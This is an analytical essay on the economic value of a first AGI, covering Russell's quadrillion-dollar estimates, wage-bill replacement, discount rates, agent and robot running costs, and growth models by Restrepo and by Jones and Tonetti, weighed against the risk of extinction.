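# The economic value of a first artificial general intelligence, and whether it outweighs the risk of catastrophe

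## The question and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do all or nearly all economically useful human work, including physical work when it controls robots. Many people who expect AGI also expect it to be worth an enormous sum, because it would supply every kind of labour at very low cost. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, given to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, the computer scientist put the figure at about 14 quadrillion (14,000 trillion) dollars.

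A common reply is that this money is worth nothing if building AGI destroys humanity. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, predicts that AI will provide "trillions of dollars" of "free labor", according to Shibu's *AI Could Cause 99% of All Workers to Be Unemployed*. He also told the podcast The Great Simplification in September 2026 that people at the leading AI laboratories may be starting to realise that they would gain nothing personally from creating something that kills everyone.

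The reply is obviously right about a world in which everyone has died. Its implications are less clear for people who must decide beforehand, without knowing whether they will get that world. People drive to collect prizes even though a prize is worth nothing to someone who dies in a crash on the way, but few would set out if the road killed half its drivers. The dispute is therefore partly about quantities, and people who argue over them often mean different things by "AGI", "value" and "catastrophe".

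### AGI and free labour

OpenAI's charter, which heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this leaves open which tasks qualify and how much "most" is. This vagueness affects any estimate of AGI's value. A system that did 60% of all work would leave 40% to people, and the number of available workers could still limit how much the economy produced.

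Other researchers define AGI by mental ability. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes the cognitive abilities of a well-educated person as its standard and excludes motor skills and specialised economic know-how. A machine could meet that standard without being able to wash a dish or do any particular job well enough to earn a wage. The same system can therefore count as AGI under one definition and fail under another, as Aguilera Briones (2026) shows in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. Even similar definitions can produce very different forecasts. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and of 2116 for the full automation of labour. Forecasts have moved since those surveys, but a gap of 69 years between such similar descriptions is a reason to ask what any forecaster means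 by AGI.

For a question about economic value, it is useful to define AGI by the work it can do. Russell defines general-purpose AI as AI that can do everything humans can do, at much lower cost and much greater scale. "Nearly everything" is safer than "everything", because customers sometimes pay for a human to do the work. A machine that danced as well as a ballerina, for example, might not sell as many tickets. Burleigh (2025), in *AI expert says it’s ‘not a question’ that AI will take over*, reports that even Yampolskiy, who predicts 99% unemployment, makes an exception for jobs where people prefer a person. In an interview with Patel, *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that are valued partly because a human took part.

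Accounts of AGI differ on whether it includes physical work. Russell has physical robots in mind as well as software, and his examples of what AGI could do include running an election, teaching a child to read, building bridges and cooking dinner for a hundred guests. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, the economist Anton Korinek (2024) defines AGI by intellectual tasks and separately assumes that robots under its control will soon be able to do any physical work. He thought such robots would probably take more than five years, though he also expected AGI to design them if people had not done so first. *Physical AI* (2026) uses the term "Physical AGI" for a system that combines broad reasoning with reliable action in the physical world. In the model in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), physical tasks need far more computing power than mental ones, and machines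 never take over some of them. If that is right, AGI would do office work well before cooking or construction, and the early gain would be only part of the total.

Korinek writes the economy after AGI as

Y = A F(K, L + M)

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital such as buildings and equipment, L is human labour, and M is machines, meaning AI computing power and robots. F is the rule that turns these inputs into output. The plus sign expresses the whole idea of free labour, since it makes a unit of machine work a perfect replacement for a unit of human work. Without M, the supply of labour grows about as fast as the working population. With M, a country can add workers by manufacturing them.

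Free labour is not literally free, since computing, energy and robots all cost money. It is better understood as work that machines do at a running cost far below a human wage, such as an hour of work that costs $1 when a person would charge $30. Strictly speaking, it is not labour either. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* defines labour as human mental and physical effort that produces something of value, and counts data centres and software as capital. On that definition, an AGI is capital that does what labour used to do, and the income from its work goes first to whoever owns it.

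### Four things called value

Suppose a family wants a grandmother's letters translated. A human translator charges $300, which is the most the family would pay. An AI company then offers an equally good translation for $5, and producing it costs the company $1.

Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. The family's purchase used to add $300 to GDP and now adds $5. Statisticians correct for falling prices, and GDP can still rise if the family spends the other $295 on something else and the translator finds different work. But output in money terms is a poor measure of the family's gain, which is $295. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, the benefit to users above what they pay.

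The developer's profit is $4, before the cost of creating the system. A company with no competitors could charge $299 and keep almost all of the gain, while several companies with equally good systems might drive the price down towards $1 and earn almost nothing. The same technology could therefore produce a vast gain that goes mostly to the developer or mostly to the public.

Human welfare, meaning how well people's lives go, is different again. It depends on what happens to the translator and on how much the family needed the $295. The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, that an extra thousand dollars is very valuable to a poor person and less so to a rich one. A tenfold rise in output would therefore not normally mean a tenfold rise in welfare.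 Welfare also includes things that GDP misses or measures badly, such as extra years of healthy life.

Russell's figure of 14 quadrillion dollars comes from a rise in world GDP, so it measures output rather than what any company could earn. A company's decisions, however, depend mainly on its own potential earnings. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy argues that a firm that is 1% better than its rivals captures more of the profits, so the risk can be worth taking for the firm even if society as a whole suffers.

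### Gains over time and gains under risk

AGI would bring its benefits year after year, and economists express such a stream as one sum, its net present value. They count later gains for less, partly because money in hand today can earn interest in the meantime. The yearly percentage by which they mark gains down is the discount rate, r. A gain that arrives a year from now is worth gain / (1 + r) today, the same gain two years from now is worth gain / (1 + r)², and so on. If it arrives every year for ever, the terms add up to a simple formula:

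V = gain / r

At a discount rate of 5%, $100 a year forever is worth $100 / 0.05 = $2,000, because $2,000 in an account that pays 5% interest yields $100 a year without running down.

The result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 2.5%, the same $100 a year is worth $4,000, so halving the rate doubles the calculated value of AGI without making AGI any more useful. If the payments begin 20 years later, their value today at 5% drops from $2,000 to about $750. The formula also assumes that the payments never stop and that somebody will always be there to receive them, assumptions that are questioned in the reply about human extinction.

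Expected value is the standard way to account for that kind of doubt. It is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A gamble with a 90% chance of winning $1,000 and a 10% chance of losing $5,000 has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $5,000, or $400, so on average the player gains. The expected value falls as the chance of losing rises, and it reaches zero when that chance is one in six. For AGI, the corresponding figure is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which building it is as good as not building it.

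The comparison with gambling is imperfect because a gambler can play a hundred times and let the wins cover the losses, whereas extinction happens once. Also, the $5,000 in the example was given, but the loss of humanity has no market price, and the break-even risk depends on how heavily that loss counts.

### Which disasters count as a catastrophe

In December 2023, Russell warned a Senate forum of catastrophic risks "up to and including human extinction" (*Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, 2023). That wording covers a wide range of disasters, and the claim that money becomes worthless holds only for the most extreme of them. If someone used AI to start a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population, the survivors would still have an economy, and perhaps an AGI to help rebuild it. Such a pandemic would be terrible, but its harm could still be weighed against the economic gain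 from AGI, as could the harm of mass unemployment.

The reply depends on "catastrophe" meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss, such as a future in which people survive but have lost control of their affairs for good. Yampolskiy also discusses "suffering risks", outcomes in which people are alive and wish they were not, which he considers worse than extinction.

Such harm could come before capable robots exist. Russell notes that AI systems can already send email, buy goods and services online (including DNA synthesis) and hire people to do things for them. Much of the economic gain from AGI depends on physical work, so the danger could arrive well before the full benefit.

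### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the case against building AGI runs as follows.

1. AGI would produce a very large gain.
2. The gain has value only to people who live to enjoy it.
3. Building AGI carries a real chance of catastrophe.
4. No gain can make up for that chance.

The conclusion is that nobody should build AGI for as long as the chance remains.

Premise 2 supports the argument less than it appears to. If catastrophe only reduced the gain to nothing, the gamble would still be worth taking at almost any odds, just as a free lottery ticket is worth having even if it probably won't win. The argument depends on the fact that extinction would also take away everything people already have, including their lives. Yampolskiy makes this point in investment terms on the Lex Fridman Podcast, warning that humanity could lose its principal, the original stake.

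Premises 1 and 3 are compatible, and Russell holds both. He thinks that AGI would have enormous economic value if people handled it well, and that developing it further at the levels of safety he saw in 2023 was an unacceptable risk. He wants developers to be required to demonstrate safety before release. Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, a system more capable than all humans combined. Free labour requires only machines that match human workers. His warning applies to those machines if they lead to superintelligence, which he expects to happen through AI systems that improve their own successors. Someone who doubts that step could accept premise 1 and still think the chance in premise 3 is fairly small.

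Premise 4 is the disputed step. Yampolskiy comes close to asserting it when he tells the Lex Fridman Podcast that being 90% safe is not enough to go after trillions of dollars of benefit, and that safety has to be 100%, indefinitely. Taken literally, this rules out even a tiny risk of extinction, however large the benefit. Jones's calculations suggest that some risk is worth taking, at least under some assumptions. In one simple model that SIEPR describes, people would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone in exchange for a 50-fold increase in consumption. But the result is sensitive to the size of the risk. When Jones doubled it, the best choice in the same model was never to run the AI.

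Yampolskiy hardly needs premise 4. He believes that nobody can control a superintelligence, and he is usually quoted as putting the chance of extinction above 99%. If the chance is that high, building one is unjustified under almost any way of weighing gains against losses. The premise matters much more in an argument with someone who puts the chance at 1% or 10% and thinks a large enough gain might justify the risk.

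## Estimates of what general machine labour would be worth

Premise 1, that AGI would produce a very large gain, usually rests on one of two calculations. The replacement method estimates how much of today's spending on human work the world would save if machines did that work. Russell's living-standards method starts from how well everyone could live if machine labour were plentiful. At a discount rate of 5%, the replacement method gives a little over 1 quadrillion dollars and Russell's gives about 14 quadrillion.

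### Replacing the work people already do

The replacement method needs figures for world output and the share of it that goes to workers. World output was $118.35 trillion in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026). The usual source for the workers' share is the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. According to Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026), the ILO's measure covers wages, salaries, employers' social contributions and the part of self-employed people's income that pays for their own work. Without self-employed income, the figure would leave out many farmers and shopkeepers whose work an AGI could also do.

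Labour's share was 53.0% in 2015, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Reduced inequalities*, and had slipped to 52.6% by 2025, according to the news site Roadblock Radio. An earlier ILO figure, in Gulf News' *Workers see dramatic fall in share of global income*, was 52.3%, but the difference comes to only about $0.4 trillion a year. The world's wage bill is therefore about

$118.35 trillion × 0.526 = $62.25 trillion a year

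and at a discount rate of 5% a saving of that size, repeated for ever, has a net present value of

$62.25 trillion / 0.05 = $1,245 trillion.

This estimate assumes that machines take over every paid job at once, that they cost nothing to run, and that the wage bill would otherwise have stayed at its 2025 level. Including running costs would lower the estimate. If the wage bill would have grown by a fraction g every year, the formula becomes V = gain / (r − g), and growth of 2% raises the estimate to $62.25 trillion / 0.03, or about $2,075 trillion.

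The wage bill also leaves out unpaid work, such as cooking at home, some of which people would gladly have a robot do. Because the World Bank converts national figures at official exchange rates, the wage bill counts an hour of work in a poor country at the low local wage, however useful the work is.

If AGI arrives before capable robots do, its value will depend heavily on how much of the world's wage bill pays for mental work. The technology executive and investor Alvin Wang Graylin (2026), in *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, puts white-collar pay at about $30 trillion a year worldwide and $9 trillion in the United States, without giving a source. If he is right, slightly less than half of the world's wage bill goes to office work, and about $32 trillion goes to everything else. Capitalised at 5%, the labour that an AGI without robots could replace would then be worth at most about $600 trillion.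 The split is rough, because many office jobs involve turning up in person and manual jobs can include mental work, such as a mechanic working out why an engine has failed.

### Raising everyone to a respectable standard of living

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, ignores the wage bill. He imagines using AI to give everyone on Earth a standard of living that people in a rich country would consider respectable. He takes this, "somewhat arbitrarily", to mean the 88th percentile in the United States, which was $100,000 a year in 2016 survey data. World GDP per head that year was $10,133, so the goal requires almost a tenfold rise in world output, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. The rest is the same arithmetic as before:

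$750 trillion − $76 trillion = $674 trillion a year

$674 trillion / 0.05 ≈ $13,500 trillion.

Russell also gives the figure of 13.5 quadrillion in a set of lecture slides. He gave 14 quadrillion in his 2023 Senate testimony and 15 quadrillion in a December 2025 podcast interview, according to Shortform's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). The 14 looks like rounding, and all three figures are close for this kind of estimate.

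The target is more generous than "respectable" implies. GDP per head counts children, so $100,000 a head means $400,000 a year for a family of four, although part of that would go to investment and public services. With a target of $50,000 a head, world output would rise to $375 trillion and the net present value would be about $6 quadrillion.

The estimate also depends on which part of it stays fixed as the world changes. Applying the tenfold rise to output in 2025 gives an extra $1,065 trillion a year, worth about $21 quadrillion. Keeping the figure of $100,000 a head instead, with a population of about 8.2 billion and no adjustment for inflation, gives an extra $702 trillion a year, worth about $14 quadrillion.

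Russell calls these sums "made-up numbers" unless one has some idea of how AI could raise living standards so far. He argues that people can consume more on average only if they produce more on average, and that automation multiplies what each person produces. If ten people could manage a fleet of a thousand driverless taxis, for example, each would provide a hundred times as much transport as a taxi driver does. Automation would also multiply each person's output in making the cars and mining the metal in them.

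Output per head has risen tenfold before, which lends the estimate some support. But that rise took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010, and needed factories, railways, electricity and much else. Russell expects AI systems to use existing technology more effectively and on a far larger scale, and does not assume a comparable set of inventions this time.

His notes mention an older estimate that is much larger than 13.5 quadrillion. The mathematician I. J. Good, who popularised the idea of an intelligence explosion, valued human-level AI at no less than "one megaKeynes", a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes. A 1963 estimate had put Keynes's contributions at £100 billion, which makes a megaKeynes about 2,200 quadrillion in 2016 dollars. Good was thinking mainly of AI's potential to ensure that the human race survived indefinitely. He later wondered whether the value should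 have been negative.

### Discount rates, start dates and slow rises

The table gives the net present value by both methods, in quadrillions of dollars, for a gain that arrives in full either at once or 20 years later.

| Discount rate | Wage bill of $62 trillion, at once | Wage bill, in 20 years | Russell's $674 trillion, at once | Russell's gain, in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.1 | 1.1 | 22.5 | 12.4 |
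| 5% | 1.2 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| 7% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 9.6 | 2.5 |

Russell's own estimate varies ninefold, from 2.5 to 22.5 quadrillion, even though none of the discount rates is unusual. The 14 quadrillion figure depends heavily on the discount rate and the start date, so it is incomplete when quoted without them.

An economy could not grow tenfold overnight, so a gradual rise is more realistic than either column. Russell values the gain at $9,400 trillion if growth phases in over ten years and $6,800 trillion if it takes twenty. Growth at a steady percentage gives about $9,700 trillion and $7,100 trillion, so his figures are about right for that path. If the economy instead added the same number of dollars every year, more of the gain would come early, and the totals would be about $10,600 trillion and $8,500 trillion. Either way, growth would have to be extraordinarily fast. A steady percentage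 means almost 26% a year over ten years or about 12% over twenty.

Russell also measures the gain against an economy that never grows. If world output would have risen by 2% a year without AGI, it would have reached $750 trillion after about 115 years, and from then on AGI would contribute nothing by his definition. Accounting for this growth makes little difference at a discount rate of 5%, because income a century away is worth so little today. The present value of the gain drops from $13.5 quadrillion to about $12.5 quadrillion. At 3%, the distant future counts for more, and the present value drops from $22.5 quadrillion to about $19 quadrillion.

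In his Senate testimony, reprinted as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell describes the prize as "a gigantic magnet in the future" whose pull strengthens as people get closer. Discounting quantifies this effect. At a 5% discount rate, a prize of 13.5 quadrillion is worth 5.1 quadrillion when it is 20 years away and 8.3 quadrillion when it is ten years away. Its present value to investors therefore rises every year, even if nobody learns anything new about what AGI could do. News that AGI will arrive sooner than expected raises that value immediately.

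Russell adds that investment in AI is a "rounding error" compared with the potential gain. He cites the investor Ian Hogarth, who found that eight organisations trying to build AGI had raised $20 billion in the first three months of 2023. That is 1/700,000 of $14 quadrillion. But the gain would be spread over the whole world, and the comparison doesn't show how much of it could reach the investors who provided the money.

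### Why the two methods disagree

The yearly gains of $62 trillion and $674 trillion differ by a factor of about eleven because the two methods assume different levels of output. In the replacement calculation, machines do the work people do now. World output stays at $118 trillion, and the gain is that nobody has to work for it. In Russell's calculation, the world produces about ten times as much of everything. That requires far more machine workers than there are human workers today, along with the buildings, energy and materials they need. Russell accepts that land and raw materials are limited, and says that not everyone will have a mansion in a private park.

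The replacement figure is the safer description of what AGI does by definition, since a machine that can do all human work can do the work that humans do now. But if machine workers were cheap, people would want more work done than is done now, just as they wanted more arithmetic done when computers became cheap. Russell's figure addresses the more interesting question of what that extra work would be worth, though it needs more assumptions.

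### Why the wage bill is neither revenue nor welfare

The $62 trillion figure is based on today's wages, which employers pay because human workers are scarce. *The Economics of Transformative AI* attributes the roughly twentyfold rise in living standards in advanced countries since the Industrial Revolution to that scarcity. Machines and capital multiplied faster than people did, so each worker became more valuable. An AGI would end the scarcity, so $62 trillion is not a reliable estimate of a future AGI industry's yearly sales.

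Suppose again that a machine can do an hour of human work for $1 instead of $30. If competition drives the price down to about $1, the work that now earns people $62 trillion a year would earn the sellers about $2 trillion. They would have to sell thirty times as many hours to earn $62 trillion. They might eventually do so, but the current wage bill is not evidence that they would.

Graylin makes a similar argument about bread. If AI lets bakeries make ten times as much of it, competition will push the price of a $4 loaf towards $0.40. He considers such falling prices incompatible with Elon Musk's prediction that US GDP will grow tenfold in a decade. This goes too far, because GDP can be corrected for falling prices. In his example, ten loaves at $0.40 bring in as much as one did at $4, so sales in dollars stay flat, but statisticians who make that correction would record a tenfold rise in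 bread production. His argument is a good reason to doubt that sellers of AI could collect tens of trillions of dollars, but it does not weaken Russell's estimate, which concerns how well people live.

The wage bill does not measure welfare either. If machines did all of today's work for nothing and people found nothing else to do, $62 trillion would pass from workers to employers and total output would stay the same. Society's gain would be the free time. Wages are a fair guide to the value of that time when a machine replaces a few people, because they can usually find other work at similar pay, but a poor guide when every job goes at once. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reports a similar warning from the economist Daron Acemoglu that cost savings are not the same as welfare gains.

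These estimates can also be too low. Ruan points out that the price of an abundant digital good may approach zero even when its benefit is immense. Most people use search engines without paying, for example, but Russell cites a survey in which the median American adult would have wanted at least $17,500 to give them up for a year. He estimates that this implies a worldwide value in the tens of trillions of dollars, a large fraction of world output at the time. People's answers to such questions are not very reliable, and nobody could collect these sums from them. Even so, if AGI could invent a few more things as useful as the search engine, the benefit might be far larger than any wage bill, and very little of it would appear as sales revenue.

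### Market sizes, forecasts and who benefits from a high figure

SpaceX, the rocket company that now also owns Musk's AI business, made the boldest commercial estimate of 2026. In the filing for its stock market launch, it claimed a total addressable market of $28.5 trillion, which it called the largest in human history, according to Fortune (2026). Reuters' *SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026) defines a total addressable market as the maximum revenue available to a company, so the figure is not a forecast of what SpaceX will earn.

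AI accounts for $26.5 trillion of the total. SpaceX attributed $22.7 trillion of that to enterprise applications, $2.4 trillion to AI infrastructure, $760 billion to consumer subscriptions and $600 billion to digital advertising. The AI portion equals more than a fifth of world output in 2025, even though it excludes China and Russia.

Graylin infers that most of the $22.7 trillion in the filing is white-collar wages that AI would replace, because the world spends only $5 to $6 trillion a year on information technology and software. SpaceX may have reasoned differently, but it is hard to see what else could account for the remaining $17 trillion or so. If he is right, the estimate values machine work at what people now earn for it, which is the mistake described above. He also says that many heads of AI laboratories and their investors privately expect the first company to reach AGI to capture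 roughly the whole white-collar wage bill.

SpaceX had a reason to prefer a large estimate because it was selling shares. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) describes it as marketing itself to investors as an AI company, although it is best known for rockets. Russell uses his estimate to explain why companies keep going despite the danger, and Shortform reports his view that investors would replace any chief executive who stopped. A large estimate also helps his case for regulation, because companies are less likely to restrain themselves when the prize is larger. People who want to build AGI and people who want governments to control it can therefore both benefit from a high estimate. Graylin, who argues that the windfall is a mirage, has invested in AI companies and describes himself as a beneficiary of the boom, so on this point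 he is arguing against his apparent interest.

Economists' forecasts are much lower, though many are not about AGI. Graylin cites Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu based this estimate on the tasks that AI could take over in the near term, so it is of little use for valuing a machine that can do every task.

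A survey by Karger and colleagues, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research in April 2026, is more relevant because it covers such a machine. They questioned economists, people in the AI industry, AI policy researchers, the general public, and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. The median forecast in every group was about 2.5% annual US growth up to 2030. They also asked about a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the median forecast for annual growth between 2025 and 2050 was 3.5% among economists, 4.0% among superforecasters and 5.3% among AI experts.

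Growth of 5.3% is about three times the 1.7% that Graylin, who reports these results, gives as the official long-run baseline, although he writes that none of them even doubles trend growth. At 5.3%, the US economy would be about 3.6 times its present size by 2050, compared with 2.4 times at the economists' 3.5% and 1.5 times at 1.7%. These gains are very large but well short of tenfold, and the people who estimated them had been told to assume something close to AGI within a few years.

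The forecasters may be too cautious, because they had never seen an economy with unlimited workers and people tend to predict growth rates close to those they know. Still, Russell's estimate depends heavily on how fast output grows. If world output grew at the AI experts' 5.3% a year, it would take about 45 years to rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion. With a discount rate of 5%, and after subtracting the 1.7% annual growth that would have happened anyway, the value falls from $13.5 quadrillion to about $3 quadrillion.

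## Running costs, physical work and bottlenecks

Premise 1, the claim that AGI would produce a very large gain, requires machines that can do human work. It also requires that machine labour be cheap and include physical jobs, and that the economy not run short of anything machines cannot supply. The estimates in quadrillions of dollars assume most of these further conditions.

### What an hour of machine work costs

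An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. An hour of its work can already cost less than California's 2026 minimum wage of $16.90. SaaStr's *An Hour With Our Top AI Agent Cost $13.42* describes a 61-minute session in which the company's marketing agent took 125 actions. At that rate, running the agent nonstop for a year would cost about $118,000. This is one firm's anecdote, and the cost would be higher if somebody had to redo the work.

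OpenAI's researchers use agents on a much larger scale. The investor Tom Tunguz reports from the company's figures that by mid-August 2026 its research staff logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human shift. The median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on running models, up from $14 in late March, and the heaviest users were spending more than $7,000. If an agent-workday is eight hours and the median researcher used about the average number of them, the median spending comes to roughly $24 per agent-hour. So the total bill can be very large even when the hourly price is low, because people buy more machine labour when it becomes useful.

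The hourly price is also a poor guide to value, since an agent might need ten hours for something a person does in one, or the reverse. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, therefore compares the cost of results. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people become better value than AI agents. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People needed about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run to improve an already highly optimised entry. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

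The best of the six was therefore better value than a specialist for budgets up to about 22 hours' pay, and worse value above that. METR considers the human figure very uncertain, and newer models have come out since. Still, an agent can be cheaper than a specialist for a small job and more expensive for a large one, and a single hourly rate would not show this.

Costs can also rise along with ability. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that over seven years the number of parameters in AI models grew about 4,000-fold, and the amount of text they generated for each task grew about 100,000-fold. If each year agents could manage tasks three times as long but cost three times as much to run, they would never become cheaper relative to people. But Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that AI prices have fallen faster than those of electricity, computing, batteries or DNA sequencing ever did.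 These findings are compatible if each new ability starts out expensive and then quickly becomes cheaper. In that case, the first AGI might cost more than the people it could replace, then become cheaper than them a few years later.

Physical work adds the cost of robots. The investment bank William Blair estimates in *The Sub-$10 Hourly Wage* that a humanoid robot costs about $100,000, and expects the price to fall to between $20,000 and $30,000 as production grows. It thinks operating costs could drop below $10 an hour by the early 2030s. RethinkX, a think tank that is enthusiastic about the technology, reports in *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026) that the cheapest full-size models already sell for well under $20,000, while high-end industrial ones cost hundreds of thousands.

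Suppose a $100,000 robot works 4,000 hours a year for five years. Its purchase price comes to $5 an hour, compared with a human wage of $30. If it works at a third of human speed, an hour's worth of human work takes it three hours and costs $15. Adding one supervisor, paid $30 an hour, for every four robots raises the total to $37.50, which is more than the human worker costs. Even a $20,000 robot would cost $25.50 for the same work. In this example, the robot's speed and need for supervision matter more than its purchase price. Sacra's *Humanoids need under $60K and human speed* finds that the economic case often fails unless robots cost less than $60,000 and work at close to human speed.

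Competition can push the price of machine work down towards the cost of supplying it, but not below that cost for long, because somebody has to make the chips and motors, power them, and replace them when they wear out. A $30,000 chip that runs nonstop for five years, for example, costs about 70 cents an hour before electricity. The price can stay well above the cost of supply if factories cannot make chips as fast as companies want them. Users then bid against each other, and an hour of computing costs as much as its next most valuable use would earn.

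### Restrepo's model: computing power as the scarce input

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo builds a theory of wages on this competition for computing power in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He treats AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into any kind of useful work, and assumes that the stock of computing power keeps growing without limit. In his model the amount of each kind of work that gets done is

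X = L + Q / α

where L is the work that people do, Q is the computing power that goes into the task, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. Bookkeeping might need 5 units of computing power an hour, for example, and surgery 100.

Before AGI, people and computers depend on each other, because each does things the other cannot. Once machines can do all the essential work, Restrepo shows that output approaches

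Y = A (Q + H)

if one leaves aside any inessential jobs that only people still do. Here Q is all the computing power in the economy, H is the human workforce converted into the computing power it would take to replace it, and A is the output from one extra unit of computing power. Output has become linear in computing power and labour, and the plus sign has the same meaning as in Korinek's equation for the economy after AGI.

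People still earn wages after AGI because their work saves computing power that has other uses. If one unit of computing power produces $2 of output, an hour of bookkeeping that saves 5 units is worth $10, and an hour of surgery that saves 100 units is worth $200. But if the stock of computing power grew a thousandfold, output would eventually grow almost in proportion while the bookkeeper still earned $10 an hour, so labour's share of income would approach zero.

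Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If some workers could raise total output by moving to a zone without AGI and producing what they used to, a competitive economy would already have moved them, so they must be producing at least as much where they are. Wages in individual occupations could still fall, and the proof doesn't hold if the zone has to compete with AI companies for scarce land or energy.

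In the model, output grows only as fast as computing power does, so the invention of AGI would not produce the gain by itself. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. By those figures, the computers could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, and replacing a billion workers would take between 10,000 and a million times as much computing power. The comparison is crude, since a machine need not copy a brain to do a job, and the estimate of the world's computing power dates from 2023. Still, it is a reason to doubt any valuation that assumes the full gain arrives on the first day.

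AGI could speed growth up further by doing scientific research. When Restrepo adds this to the model, the growth rate of output becomes the growth rate of computing power multiplied by (1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β were 3 and computing power grew by 15% a year, output would grow by 20%. That is extremely fast but steady, and output would grow explosively only if computing power did too.

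### When one kind of work stays scarce

Restrepo's result applies once machines do all the "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs to keep growing, such as producing food and energy. A shortage of electricians, for example, might stop growth. He contrasts bottleneck work with "supplementary" work, such as hospitality and the arts, which the economy could keep growing without.

Suppose an economy has only two kinds of work, designing houses and building them, and spends half its money on each. Economists often describe such a case with a constant-elasticity production function:

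Y = [½ D^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ B^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, D is the amount of design work and B is the amount of building work. The number σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of the other. At zero they are like left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless by themselves. When σ is below 1 the two are complements, and the economy cannot do without either. At σ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to

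Y = 1 / (0.5/D + 0.5/B)

If D and B both start at 1, output is 1. Ten times as much design work raises output to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. As design work grows without limit, output approaches 2.

Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti give the general rule in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). If tasks that account for a share s of spending become free, output rises by a factor of

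(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

If s is one half, this gives 2 when σ is 0.5 but only 1.35 when σ is 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer. The gain grows without limit as σ approaches 1, so the result depends heavily on σ, which economists cannot measure well.

The rule assumes that nothing else changes, so the designers in this example are left idle. If they all became builders, and were equally good at it, building work would double and output would reach 4 instead of 2. The table shows how many times larger output would become in an economy where labour is the only input.

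| Share of spending that becomes free | σ = 0.3, displaced workers idle | σ = 0.3, all change jobs | σ = 0.5, displaced workers idle | σ = 0.5, all change jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.19 | 1.78 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| One half | 1.35 | 2.69 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |

The largest figures are not realistic, because 95% of the workforce could not move into the last 5% of jobs without many more tools and buildings. But retraining clearly matters. If displaced workers stayed idle, the tenfold rise in output that Russell imagines would require machines to do 90% of work by value at σ = 0.5, and about 99.5% at σ = 0.3.

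### Automating only remote work

Physical work is the most obvious potential bottleneck. Restrepo includes it by treating Q as a bundle of computing power and energy that AI uses to control machines. This is reasonable for the long run, but it leaves open what happens if AI can do office work years before robots can cook or lay pipes.

In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Matthew Barnett estimates the gain in that case. He used the language model GPT-4o to classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and it classified 34% of them as tasks people could do remotely. An earlier study had found that 37% of US jobs, which pay 46% of wages, could be done entirely from home. Barnett's stricter count found that the five most important tasks could all be done remotely in only 13% of occupations.

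He then applied the same kind of production function to remote and in-person work. He assumed that AI multiplied the supply of remote workers by 100 to 1,000, and that half of the people it displaced moved into in-person work. The US economy roughly doubles at σ = 0.5 and grows more than tenfold at σ = 10. Spread over a decade, these gains mean annual growth of over 7% and over 25%, respectively.

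The low estimate is easy to reproduce. Making 34% of work free raises output by a factor of 1.52 at σ = 0.5. The displaced workers add 26% to the supply of in-person work, which brings the factor to about 1.9. Barnett therefore disagrees with Jones and Tonetti about the value of σ, not about the arithmetic.

Barnett thinks the high estimate is more likely. During the pandemic, roughly a third of US workers switched to remote work, yet output fell by only about 9%, and he attributes much of that fall to people who stopped working altogether. He also cites a review of 72 studies that compared workers with and without a college education. Most of its estimates of σ fell between 1 and 3, and the true value may be closer to 4.

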